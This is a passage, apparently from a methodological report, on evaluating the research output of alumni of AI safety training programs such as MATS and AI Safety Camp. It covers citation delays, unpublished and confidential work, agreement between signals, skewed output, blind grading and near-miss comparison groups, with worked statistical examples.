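Wang and colleagues found that over windows shorter than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. They became more likely only from the fourth year, and because of citations from other fields, since they did no better than ordinary papers within their own. Wang and colleagues warn that this delay is a particular problem in judging junior researchers, whose papers are all recent. Waiting two years before counting citations may be enough for typical papers,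 but it would still underrate an alumnus with an unusual idea.

Their score may not measure novelty. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) compared it with labels such as "new finding" that experts had given to biomedical papers on a recommendation website. The score matched expectations for only some of the labels, while an older score based on rare pairs, rather than entirely new ones, mostly matched. The test included only papers that experts had recommended, which may have hidden part of the link between the scores and the labels.

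Others have found that delayed recognition is rare. *The myth of delayed recognition*, in The Scientist, describes an analysis of 450,000 articles indexed in 1980, and *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports a similar conclusion from other work. But the analysis of 1980 articles looked for papers with few citations for five years and a great many over the next 15. Wang and colleagues found a milder delay of a few years, which can be common among novel papers even if the extreme cases are rare.

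Other theorists who have read the drafts can vouch for slow work. People in neighboring fields and in industry are also worth asking, since they may recognize a new idea first. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that patents began citing novel papers sooner than they cited other papers.

### Memos and help to colleagues

Policy alumni often write for a handful of readers. A four-page memo that persuades an official to change a testing requirement may never become public, and the final rule won't cite it. The official can say whether the memo changed the decision, and a specialist can check its claims if the official agrees to share it. Both checks are necessary because a memo with factual errors can still persuade an official.

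Help to colleagues is even harder to see. Suppose Ben reads a draft of Ana's paper and asks where her test examples came from. She reruns the monitor on new examples, and the 95% in her abstract drops to about half. His question may be the most useful thing he contributes all year, but he gets an acknowledgment at most, and Ana's corrected paper will probably get fewer citations than the uncorrected one would have.

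*Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) studied who gets left off author lists. The researchers used payroll records from university research grants to identify 128,859 people in 9,778 teams, and matched the teams to 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents. Only 17% of these people were named as an author or inventor on anything published from 2014 to 2016. The share was 46% for faculty, 19% for graduate students and 9% for research staff. Many of the other 83% may have done work that didn't merit authorship, so they weren't necessarily denied credit.

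Women were 13% less likely to be named on a given article than men with the same job title on the same team, after adjusting for days worked. In a separate survey of 2,660 published scientists, 43% of women and 38% of men said they had been left off a paper they had contributed to. The most common reason they gave was that others had underestimated their contribution. Fewer than 10% of the 28,000 scientists invited took part, and those who felt unfairly treated may have been more likely to respond. Still, if AI safety teams behave similarly, ratings based on paper counts will tend to place women below men who did the same work.

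Colleagues are the obvious people to ask about contributions that leave little public trace. A program can ask each alumnus who, apart from the authors, did most to improve their last piece of research, and what that person changed. Comments on drafts and code often survive with dates, so the answer is fairly easy to check.

### The dispute over AI Safety Camp's papers

When AI Safety Camp's organizers appealed for donations in 2024, a critic went through the eight papers listed on the fundraising page. Six dated from 2021 or earlier. Of the other two, one was in what the critic called a second-tier journal and one was at a NeurIPS workshop. The critic thought this was poor for a program whose latest edition had 52 participants. The critic also argued that a few pieces of research account for most of the value, so the right measure was the total value of what alumni of the previous two years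 later produced, which nobody in the discussion had time to estimate.

The organizers replied that the list covered only work done in the camp, which trains beginners and doesn't push them to submit to selective conferences. They argued that most of the AI safety research people now value did not first appear in a peer-reviewed journal. They saw papers as part of a "sanity check" and said they would worry if papers, grants and jobs declined from one edition to the next.

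The list is too short to support either side. Six papers from 2018 to 2021 is 1.5 a year, so an unchanged rate would produce about three in the next two years. If papers arrive at random, the chance of getting exactly two is 22% at the old rate and 25% at half that rate. Two papers are therefore about as likely whether or not the camp's output halved, so the critic couldn't infer a decline from them and the organizers couldn't use them as a sanity check.

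The organizers' point about journals is probably true, but it is weaker than it seems because little machine learning research first appears in a journal anyway, and a count that included preprints would still have included work such as the steering paper from MATS. More importantly, most good work can appear outside peer review even if most work outside peer review is weak. Suppose a field produces 1,000 forum posts and 100 papers a year, of which 20 posts and 10 papers are excellent. Two thirds of the excellent work is in posts, but a paper is five times as likely as a post to be excellent.

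The critic was right to ask about the value of all the research, but if a few pieces account for most of that value, two years is too short to judge it, since the best piece may not exist yet. Alumni's later work also has other causes. The organizers' example of a productive alumnus, Marius Hobbhahn, went on to MATS, so both programs could claim the same papers. Another alumnus wrote that his camp project was continuing at Apollo, and a reader pointed out that work there is proprietary. That explains why the project had no paper, but it doesn't show that it was good.

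The most useful evidence came from reading the research itself. The organizers linked to about 50 pieces from past camps, including forum posts, and the critic assessed one that cited a post the critic had written. The critic rated it slightly below that earlier post, which had taken nine person-weeks and wasn't quite good enough to publish, and guessed that the camp's team had spent 24 person-weeks. A team member estimated 12 to 15, by beginners working part-time. One reader's assessment of one post can't establish the quality of the camps' research, but several specialists could have graded a random ten of the 50 pieces in a few days.

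### Testing for the bias

A program can test for this bias by comparing groups that publish at different rates. Suppose a panel grades one piece of written work from each alumnus, published or not, with these results:

| Group | Have a paper after 18 months | Average soundness grade (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research at universities | 80% | 3.3 |
| Empirical research at companies | 45% | 3.4 |
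| Policy research | 20% | 3.2 |

The grades are nearly equal, so the paper count mostly reflects what each employer allows and what each track usually publishes. If the policy grade were 2.3, the policy work might be weaker, or a panel of machine learning researchers might be judging it by the wrong standards. Adding policy specialists to the panel would help show which explanation is correct.

MATS could start on the employer comparison now, because its 2025 survey asked the same people about their publications and their employers. MATS tabulated each by cohort but did not compare the two. It would first need to check the employer data, because the table lists 94% of respondents from the 8.1 extension at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone was counted in both categories.

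The other test is to ask about people with no papers. MATS says publication is a narrow outcome that doesn't capture every kind of impact, and its tracker provides a list to sample from. In May 2026, 92 of the 295 people in cohorts 5 to 8 had no tracked paper. MATS could pick 30 of them at random and ask their current supervisors what unpublished research these alumni had done, using the same kind of questionnaire as for other employers. If nine of the 30 had done strong work, the share among all 92 would be between about 15% and 50%.

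Supervisors tend to be generous, so the sample should also include 30 alumni who have papers. If supervisors praise both groups equally, either papers or supervisors' praise is a poor guide to research quality. Asking for a document that a specialist can read would help show which. Some of the 92 will have no supervisor or will have left research, and the program should report how many.

### Recording unpublished work and checking the claims

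The simplest remedy is a confidential summary. The alumnus writes a page on the question, method, result and who used it, and explains what must stay secret and for how long. Someone who relied on the work confirms the summary, and a specialist approved by the employer reads the underlying document. The program publishes only the number of summaries and their grades.

Another remedy is to use separate criteria for each track, as MATS already does for applicants. It scores empirical applicants partly on technical execution, which it replaces with analytical communication for policy applicants. According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, policy and strategy applicants whom at least one mentor had ranked outscored unranked ones in about 71% of pairs. The criteria agree fairly well with mentors' choices, but MATS hasn't tested them on alumni research. A writing test did little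 better than guessing, at 53%, though only 82 people took it.

Separate criteria make it harder to compare tracks, and specialists may set an easy standard for their own track. Only the criteria for importance need to differ, though. A memo and a machine learning paper can both contain false claims, so reviewers can score soundness on the same scale for everyone, which limits both problems.

A more serious problem with confidential summaries is that their claims are easy to inflate because nobody can check them. The alumnus wants credit, the program wants a good result, and the supervisor may have hired the alumnus and want to justify that decision. A program could even make its record look better by sending more alumni to secretive employers.

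Random checks make it riskier to exaggerate confidential work. Suppose ten alumni have published strong papers and ten more claim strong confidential work. If specialists read four of the ten confidential projects, picked at random, and find that only two are strong, the best estimate is 15 strong researchers rather than 20. Four checks leave a wide margin of error, so the program should publish the number of checks with the estimate. If an employer won't let even one specialist read the work, the program should record that work as "could not assess" and count it as neither a success nor a failure.

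## Putting the signals together and reporting them

Before combining paper counts, ratings, grades and records of uptake for the same alumni, it makes sense to check whether these signals put the same people near the top. If they don't, an average of them is hard to interpret.

### Whether the signals agree

MATS fellows write research plans during the program. MATS compared each plan's grade with the fellow's average mentor rating and with the publications in its tracker.

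| Cohort | ρ with mentor rating | 95% range | Fellows with both scores | ρ with having published | ρ with number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.44 | 72 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 8.0 | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 | 98 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9.0 | 0.06 | −0.15 to 0.27 | 86 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

*Rank correlations of research plan grades with other signals at MATS.*

The ranges are approximate confidence intervals calculated from the correlation, ρ, and the number of fellows, n. The calculation converts the correlation to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both results back to correlations. For cohort 7.0, z is 0.234 and the margin is 1.96/√69 = 0.236. That gives z values from −0.002 to 0.470, or correlations from about 0.00 to 0.44.

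These figures don't establish that the correlation with mentor ratings declined across cohorts, although MATS describes it as decreasing. The gap between cohorts 7.0 and 9.0 is 0.17, with a range from about −0.15 to 0.5. Even if the true correlation had been the same in all three cohorts, the results would have come out in falling order about one time in six. MATS also changed its grading criteria between cohorts, which could cause a decline by itself. Pooling the cohorts gives a correlation of 0.13, with a range from about 0.00 to 0.25, so the two signals agree weakly if at all.

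The correlations with publications are all within 0.08 of zero. In cohort 9.0 they could not have been very high, because only 12 of the 87 people had published. Even if those 12 had written the 12 best plans, the correlation with having published would be only 0.60.

MATS may be right to conclude that mentor ratings are the "cleaner instrument", but a weak correlation between two signals doesn't show which one is the problem. A third signal could help. If a panel that had seen neither the mentor ratings nor the plan grades gave grades that correlated at 0.4 with the mentor ratings and at 0.05 with the plan grades, the plan grades would probably be the problem.

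Strong agreement between signals can also mislead. Ana's mentor rates her highly because she reports that her monitor catches 95% of sabotage. Reviewers accept her paper for the same reason, and other researchers cite the figure. All three signals rest on the same wrong number, which nobody checked. Agreement is better evidence when the people behind each signal worked from different information.

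### How unreliable scores hide agreement

Random errors in two signals make them agree less than the things they measure. Statisticians call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of signal 1 × reliability of signal 2)

Suppose mentor ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and plan grades from a single reader have a reliability of 0.3, which are plausible values given the research on supervisors and reviewers. If the qualities behind the two scores correlate at 0.5, the scores will correlate at 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.3) = 0.19. Even if both scores measured the same quality, they would correlate at only 0.39.

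A correlation of 0.19 is hard to detect in a small cohort. With 60 fellows, its confidence interval would run from −0.06 to 0.43, so the evaluator couldn't rule out zero. The evaluator would need about 200 fellows to have an 80% chance of ruling it out.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the true correlation. Dividing MATS's pooled 0.13 by 0.39 gives about 0.33. But the division also widens the range, to roughly 0.01 to 0.64, and the reliabilities are guesses about ordinary ratings rather than measurements of MATS's own. A program that publishes a corrected figure should put the uncorrected one beside it.

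Making the scores more reliable is better than correcting for their unreliability. Having five readers grade each plan instead of one would raise the reliability of the grades from 0.3 to 0.68 and the expected correlation from 0.19 to 0.29. About 90 fellows would then be enough to detect it.

### Papers from training and later careers

Early results also need to correlate with later ones if a funder wants to use them as predictors. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025), in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, tested this with records of 255 graduates of two programs that train doctors to do medical research, at the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. All of the graduates had finished their postgraduate training.

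The researchers counted each graduate's papers and first-author papers from the PhD and looked up the journals' impact factors. They then tried to predict which graduates would work somewhere that suited their training, such as a university, a government agency or a drug company, rather than in private practice, consulting, law or finance. Their model couldn't predict this, even with the publication data added to grades, test scores and time to degree.

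Brass and colleagues acknowledge that 255 graduates may be too few. They fitted the model to 70% of the group and tested it on the rest, about 77 people per test. In their larger national survey, 80% of graduates had a suitable workplace. If the share was similar here, each test included only about 15 people without one and could easily have missed a modest link.

The outcome measured in the study is also a kind of placement, which shows little about research quality. The study is therefore a reason not to use early papers to predict who will stay in research, but it doesn't show whether early papers predict good research.

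There is some evidence that scientists' past citation impact predicts their later impact, at least for those who keep publishing. *A framework for the measurement and prediction of an individual scientist's performance* (Põder, 2015) followed 1,356 Estonian scientists over six five-year periods. It calculated an impact rate for each scientist in each period from their citations, dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors. The rates in neighboring periods correlated at 0.45, so one period accounted for about 20% of the variation in the next.

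Põder argues that using this information to choose people is rational. But he included only scientists with at least five papers, which most new alumni don't have. He also points out that a wrong indicator can predict its own future values as well as a correct one. For example, a famous mentor could raise an alumnus's citations in both periods.

### How a few people can decide a cohort's average

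Suppose 59 of a cohort's 60 alumni each do research worth 1 unit, and the last does research worth 61. The cohort's average is 2, but without her it would be 1, so a program that happened to admit her would look twice as good as one that didn't.

Research output is very uneven. *Top Research Performance Over Time* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) studied 152,043 Polish scientists from 1992 to 2021. The most productive 10% accounted for almost half of the output, the top 5% for about 30% and the top 1% for about 10%. These shares barely changed over the 30 years, even though Polish science grew enormously.

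Researchers often model such unevenness with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of each person's output follows a bell curve. This distribution arises when output is the product of several factors. A researcher who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of five skills would then produce 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as much. If the skills were added instead, the researcher would produce only 1.5 times as much.

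The spread of the bell curve, σ, determines how much depends on the best people:

share held by the top 5% = Φ(σ − 1.645)

standard error of the cohort's mean, as a share of the mean = √((e^(σ²) − 1)/n)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and n is the number of alumni. In a cohort of 60, the top 5% is three people.

| σ | Share of total value held by the top 3 of 60 | Standard error of the mean |
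|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 26% | 17% |
| 1.27 | 35% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 38% |

With σ = 1.5, the difference between two equally good cohorts would have a standard error of about 53% of the mean (38% × √2). A gap as large as the mean could therefore be luck, so one cohort would have to do at least twice as well as another before the difference was clear. With σ = 1.0, about 1.6 times as well would be enough.

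Nobody has measured σ for the value of AI safety research, so 1.5 is an assumption. The middle row uses the spread that Põder found in Estonian scientists' impact rates. *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011) gives a variance of about 1.3 for the citations of individual papers, adjusted for field and year, which corresponds to a σ of 1.14. Both figures come from citations. Value could be more uneven than citations if a few results change what AI companies do, or less uneven because researchers tend to cite whatever others already cite.

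Uneven past output doesn't have to mean uneven ability either. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a review by a careers advice organization, compares this to a lottery, which has a few huge winners even though every ticket had the same chance. The organization guesses that future output is still uneven in some important fields, though less so than past output suggests. A funder who sees one brilliant alumnus from a program shouldn't assume that the program is good at finding such people.

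An evaluator should report typical work and outstanding work separately. For typical work, the median is steadier than the mean. With σ = 1.5, its standard error is about 24%, compared with 38% for the mean. Panel grades behave somewhat like the median, because if the scale stops at 10, a paper 50 times as valuable as the average one can't raise the mean grade very far. The mean grade is therefore a reasonable summary of typical work but a poor estimate of total value, so the evaluator should also describe the best pieces individually.

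### A full evaluation of 60 alumni

Suppose a program with 60 alumni wants to use all of this. It collects each signal when that signal becomes useful.

| When | What the program collects | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| End of program | Each fellow's written work, panel grades for a sample, mentors' answers about who did what, dated forecasts | Which mentors and projects to support next |
| 18 months later | Papers by everyone on the enrollment list, new panel grades, supervisors' answers, summaries of confidential work | Whether a funder should renew the grant |
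| 4 years later | Citations adjusted for field and year, uptake that has lasted, errors that others have found | Whether the early signals were any good |

The first round can't rely on papers. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, over 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle when the program ended. By the last round, a paper that appeared 18 months after the program will have had two and a half years to collect citations. The program can also use that round to compare its mentors' forecasts and the panel's first grades with what happened.

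The panel doesn't have time to read everyone's work at 18 months, so the program gives it 25 pieces, one by each of ten standouts and one by each of 15 alumni drawn at random from the other 50. The program picks the standouts by criteria it wrote down in advance, such as high mentor scores or work that outsiders already use. Drawing all 25 at random would miss the best alumnus 58% of the time, and reading only the standouts' work would show nothing about the other alumni.

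The standouts average 7.2 out of 10 for soundness and the other 15 average 5.1. Each average has to count for the number of alumni it represents:

(10 × 7.2 + 50 × 5.1) / 60 = 5.45

Averaging the 25 grades without weights would give 5.94, and averaging only the standouts' grades would give 7.2. With the weights, the program also gains nothing by putting its favorites in the standout group.

The 15 are a sample, so the result has a margin of error. If their grades have a standard deviation of 1.5, the true figure for all 60 is probably between 4.9 and 6.0. Ana is one of the standouts because a company uses her monitor. Her work gets a 1, and the other nine standouts average 7.9.

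The program can use the same method to estimate how many alumni produced excellent work. Suppose four standouts and one of the 15 get an 8 or higher. Each of the 15 represents 50/15 = 3.3 people, so the estimate is 4 + 3.3, or about 7 of the 60. This estimate depends heavily on one person, so the true number could be anywhere from 5 to 18. The program could then report the following results.

| Signal | Result | Basis |
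|---|---|---|
| Soundness of work, out of 10 | 5.45 (4.9 to 6.0); outside papers averaged 5.6 | All 10 standouts and a random 15 of the other 50 |
| Alumni with work graded 8 or higher | About 7 (5 to 18) | The same 25 |
| Alumni with at least one paper | 37 of 60 | Search for everyone; 9 never confirmed their list |
| Alumni whose work an unrelated group uses | 6 of 60 | Confirmed by the users |
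| Alumni with strong confidential work | 5 claimed | Specialists read 2 and found 1 strong |
| Could not assess | 3 of 60 | Employers refused access |

*Results for an imaginary cohort, 18 months after the program.*

A few rules would make any such report easier to trust:

1. Choose the main measure and its date before the cohort starts. MATS's 2026 study of its selection process contains 31 analyses and doesn't correct for how many comparisons it makes. If 31 unrelated tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be an 80% chance of at least one. MATS relies mainly on whether a result repeats in several cohorts, which is a sensible safeguard, but a program with one cohort doesn't have it.
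2. Give the count behind every percentage. The summary of *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that 64% of "those who shared more details" accepted a job offer. Only about 39 of the 72 respondents had got past a first interview, so the 64% is probably 25 people at most.
3. Give a range for every estimate, and say how many alumni nobody could find or assess.
4. Describe the best work separately, and say how many pieces the program searched to find it.
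5. Publish the results even if they are disappointing. A program that reports only its good cohorts makes all its figures useless.

### One score or a table

Papers, uptake and soundness are different things, and if a report combines them into a single score, the weights can decide how programs rank. Such a score would still be convenient for funders who have to rank 20 programs. Combining signals helps when they measure the same thing and their errors are independent, which is why a panel averages its readers' scores.

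Suppose program X has an average soundness grade of 6.5 out of 10, and 40% of its alumni have published. Program Y has a grade of 5.5, and 70% have published. On a scale of 0 to 100, equal weights give X a composite score of 52.5 and Y a score of 62.5. If soundness counts four times as much as publication, X gets 60 and Y gets 58. A reader who sees only the final scores can't tell that the ranking depends on the weights. Anyone who publishes a composite score should also publish its parts and check whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights.

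*An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) kept its signals separate. The award gives scientists $2.5 million over five years for unusually ambitious medical research. The team compared 35 winners with several other groups, including 35 similar scientists on ordinary grants and 39 investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which also funds risky research. It recruited 94 experts, who graded 108 sets of up to five papers without knowing which type of grant had funded the work.

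The results are in separate tables for output, citations, expert-judged impact and expert-judged innovativeness. This was a good decision, because two of the results could have canceled out in a composite. The award produced fewer papers than randomly chosen sets of ordinary grants with the same total cost, but its papers did as well or better on citations.

The study has weaknesses that a training program could avoid. The experts read only the top papers, which were chosen in different ways. Twenty-six of the winners picked their own, program officers picked for 12 of the ordinary grants, and a formula picked the rest. The experts could also see the authors' names and the journals. The summary tables mark results only as better (green), similar (yellow) or worse (red), so readers have to check the main text to see how large a difference is.

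### What a program can claim without a comparison group

From the results above, the imaginary program can say that its alumni's work is about as sound as the outside papers its panel read, and that six alumni produced research that unrelated groups use. These two claims about the alumni may be all a funder or employer needs.

These signals can't show that the program made its alumni's research better. The program admitted people who were already good, and most junior researchers improve over 18 months wherever they are. Comparing alumni's work from before and after the program doesn't solve this, since rejected applicants may have improved just as much. Asking alumni to guess what they would have done otherwise doesn't solve it either.

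The obvious comparison group is applicants who almost got in. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. Those on the list who never got a place probably differ little from the last people admitted. MATS says that ranking applicants precisely within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Applications don't contain much information, and reviewers often read them quickly. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* gives the example of Berkeley's AI doctoral program, which expects first-round reviewers to spend about 10 minutes on each application.

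*An Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's New Innovator Award* (Tinkle et al., 2016) compared 115 winners of a grant for early-career scientists with 120 finalists who had scored well but received no award. The two groups published similar numbers of papers and were about equally successful at winning later grants, but the winners' papers appeared in journals with higher impact scores.

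Their survey was too small to settle much, with answers from just 49 winners and 36 finalists. Only one of 11 comparisons was statistically significant: 41% of winners had had their research on a journal cover, compared with 17% of finalists. Eleven independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 43% of the time. But the winners were also ahead on honors, press coverage and expanding their laboratories, so the survey may have missed real differences.

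Tinkle and colleagues also left out finalists who won the award in a later year. That probably removed some of the best people from the comparison group and made the award look more effective. A training program would make the same mistake if it dropped rejected applicants who got in on their second try. It should keep them in the comparison group and report how many later joined the program.

### Grading accepted and near-miss applicants blind

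The program should choose the near-miss group from its scores or waiting list before anyone looks up what those people did. Someone outside the program then searches for both groups' work in the same way, with a cutoff 18 months after the admission decision. The search leaves out the program project, because rejected applicants had no mentor to help them with one. The person who did the search removes names and affiliations and mixes the two groups' work before the panel grades it. The analyst sees only "group A" and "group B" until the calculations are done. Asking panel members to guess each author's group shows whether the blinding worked.

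Applicants may not have expected the program to use their data this way, so the application form should ask for permission.

People with no written work make the comparison harder. Suppose 24 of 30 accepted fellows have work to grade, with an average of 5.5, and 12 of 30 near-misses do, with an average of 6.0. The fellows' average may be lower because the program helped some of them finish modest work when they would otherwise have finished nothing. A fairer comparison uses the share of each whole group that produced work graded 6 or higher. If 10 of the 30 fellows and 6 of the 30 near-misses did, the program is ahead by 13 percentage points. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −9 to 35 points, so the program would need to pool several cohorts or combine its data with other programs'.

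A near-miss comparison measures the program's effect on people close to the admissions cutoff. If three alumni account for nearly half of a cohort's value, they were probably well above the cutoff, and the comparison provides little evidence of what the program did for them. But applicants that strong were also the most likely to succeed without the program. The result is most useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places, since those would go to applicants near the cutoff.

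### Whether there is time to wait

One round of reading is fairly cheap. If three readers spend three hours apiece on each of 25 alumni pieces and 15 outside papers, the round takes 360 hours and costs $36,000 at $100 an hour. On MATS's autumn 2026 terms, stipends and compute for 60 fellows over ten weeks come to about $1.8 million, so the round would add about 2% to that cost. It would pay for itself if it had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a change that made the next cohort 20% more valuable.

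Expert time is the more serious concern. 360 hours would be enough to mentor 18 fellows for ten weeks at two hours a week each. Not every reader has to be a potential mentor, and MATS has already had alumni grade research plans. But if a program uses its mentors as readers, the lost mentoring may outweigh what it learns. A program shouldn't hold the round if no result would change its plans.

Some people who run training programs have a more fundamental objection, that an evaluation would come too late to inform the decisions it was meant for. They expect AI to match human abilities within a few years, so every cohort matters, but a program's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. By the time an evaluation was ready, the program would have admitted several more cohorts.

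This is a good argument against delaying a cohort or waiting for citations. It is a much weaker argument against evaluation itself, because older cohorts have already had time to publish. By May 2026, the fellows in MATS's cohort 6 had about two years to publish, and a panel could grade a sample of their work within weeks. A program could compare past fellows with past applicants who narrowly missed admission on the same schedule, without rejecting or delaying any new applicants. The end-of-program round also gives results before the next cohort begins.

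Short timelines change which rounds are worth paying for. A program that expects to run only three more cohorts should skip the four-year round and spend the money on more readers for the first round.
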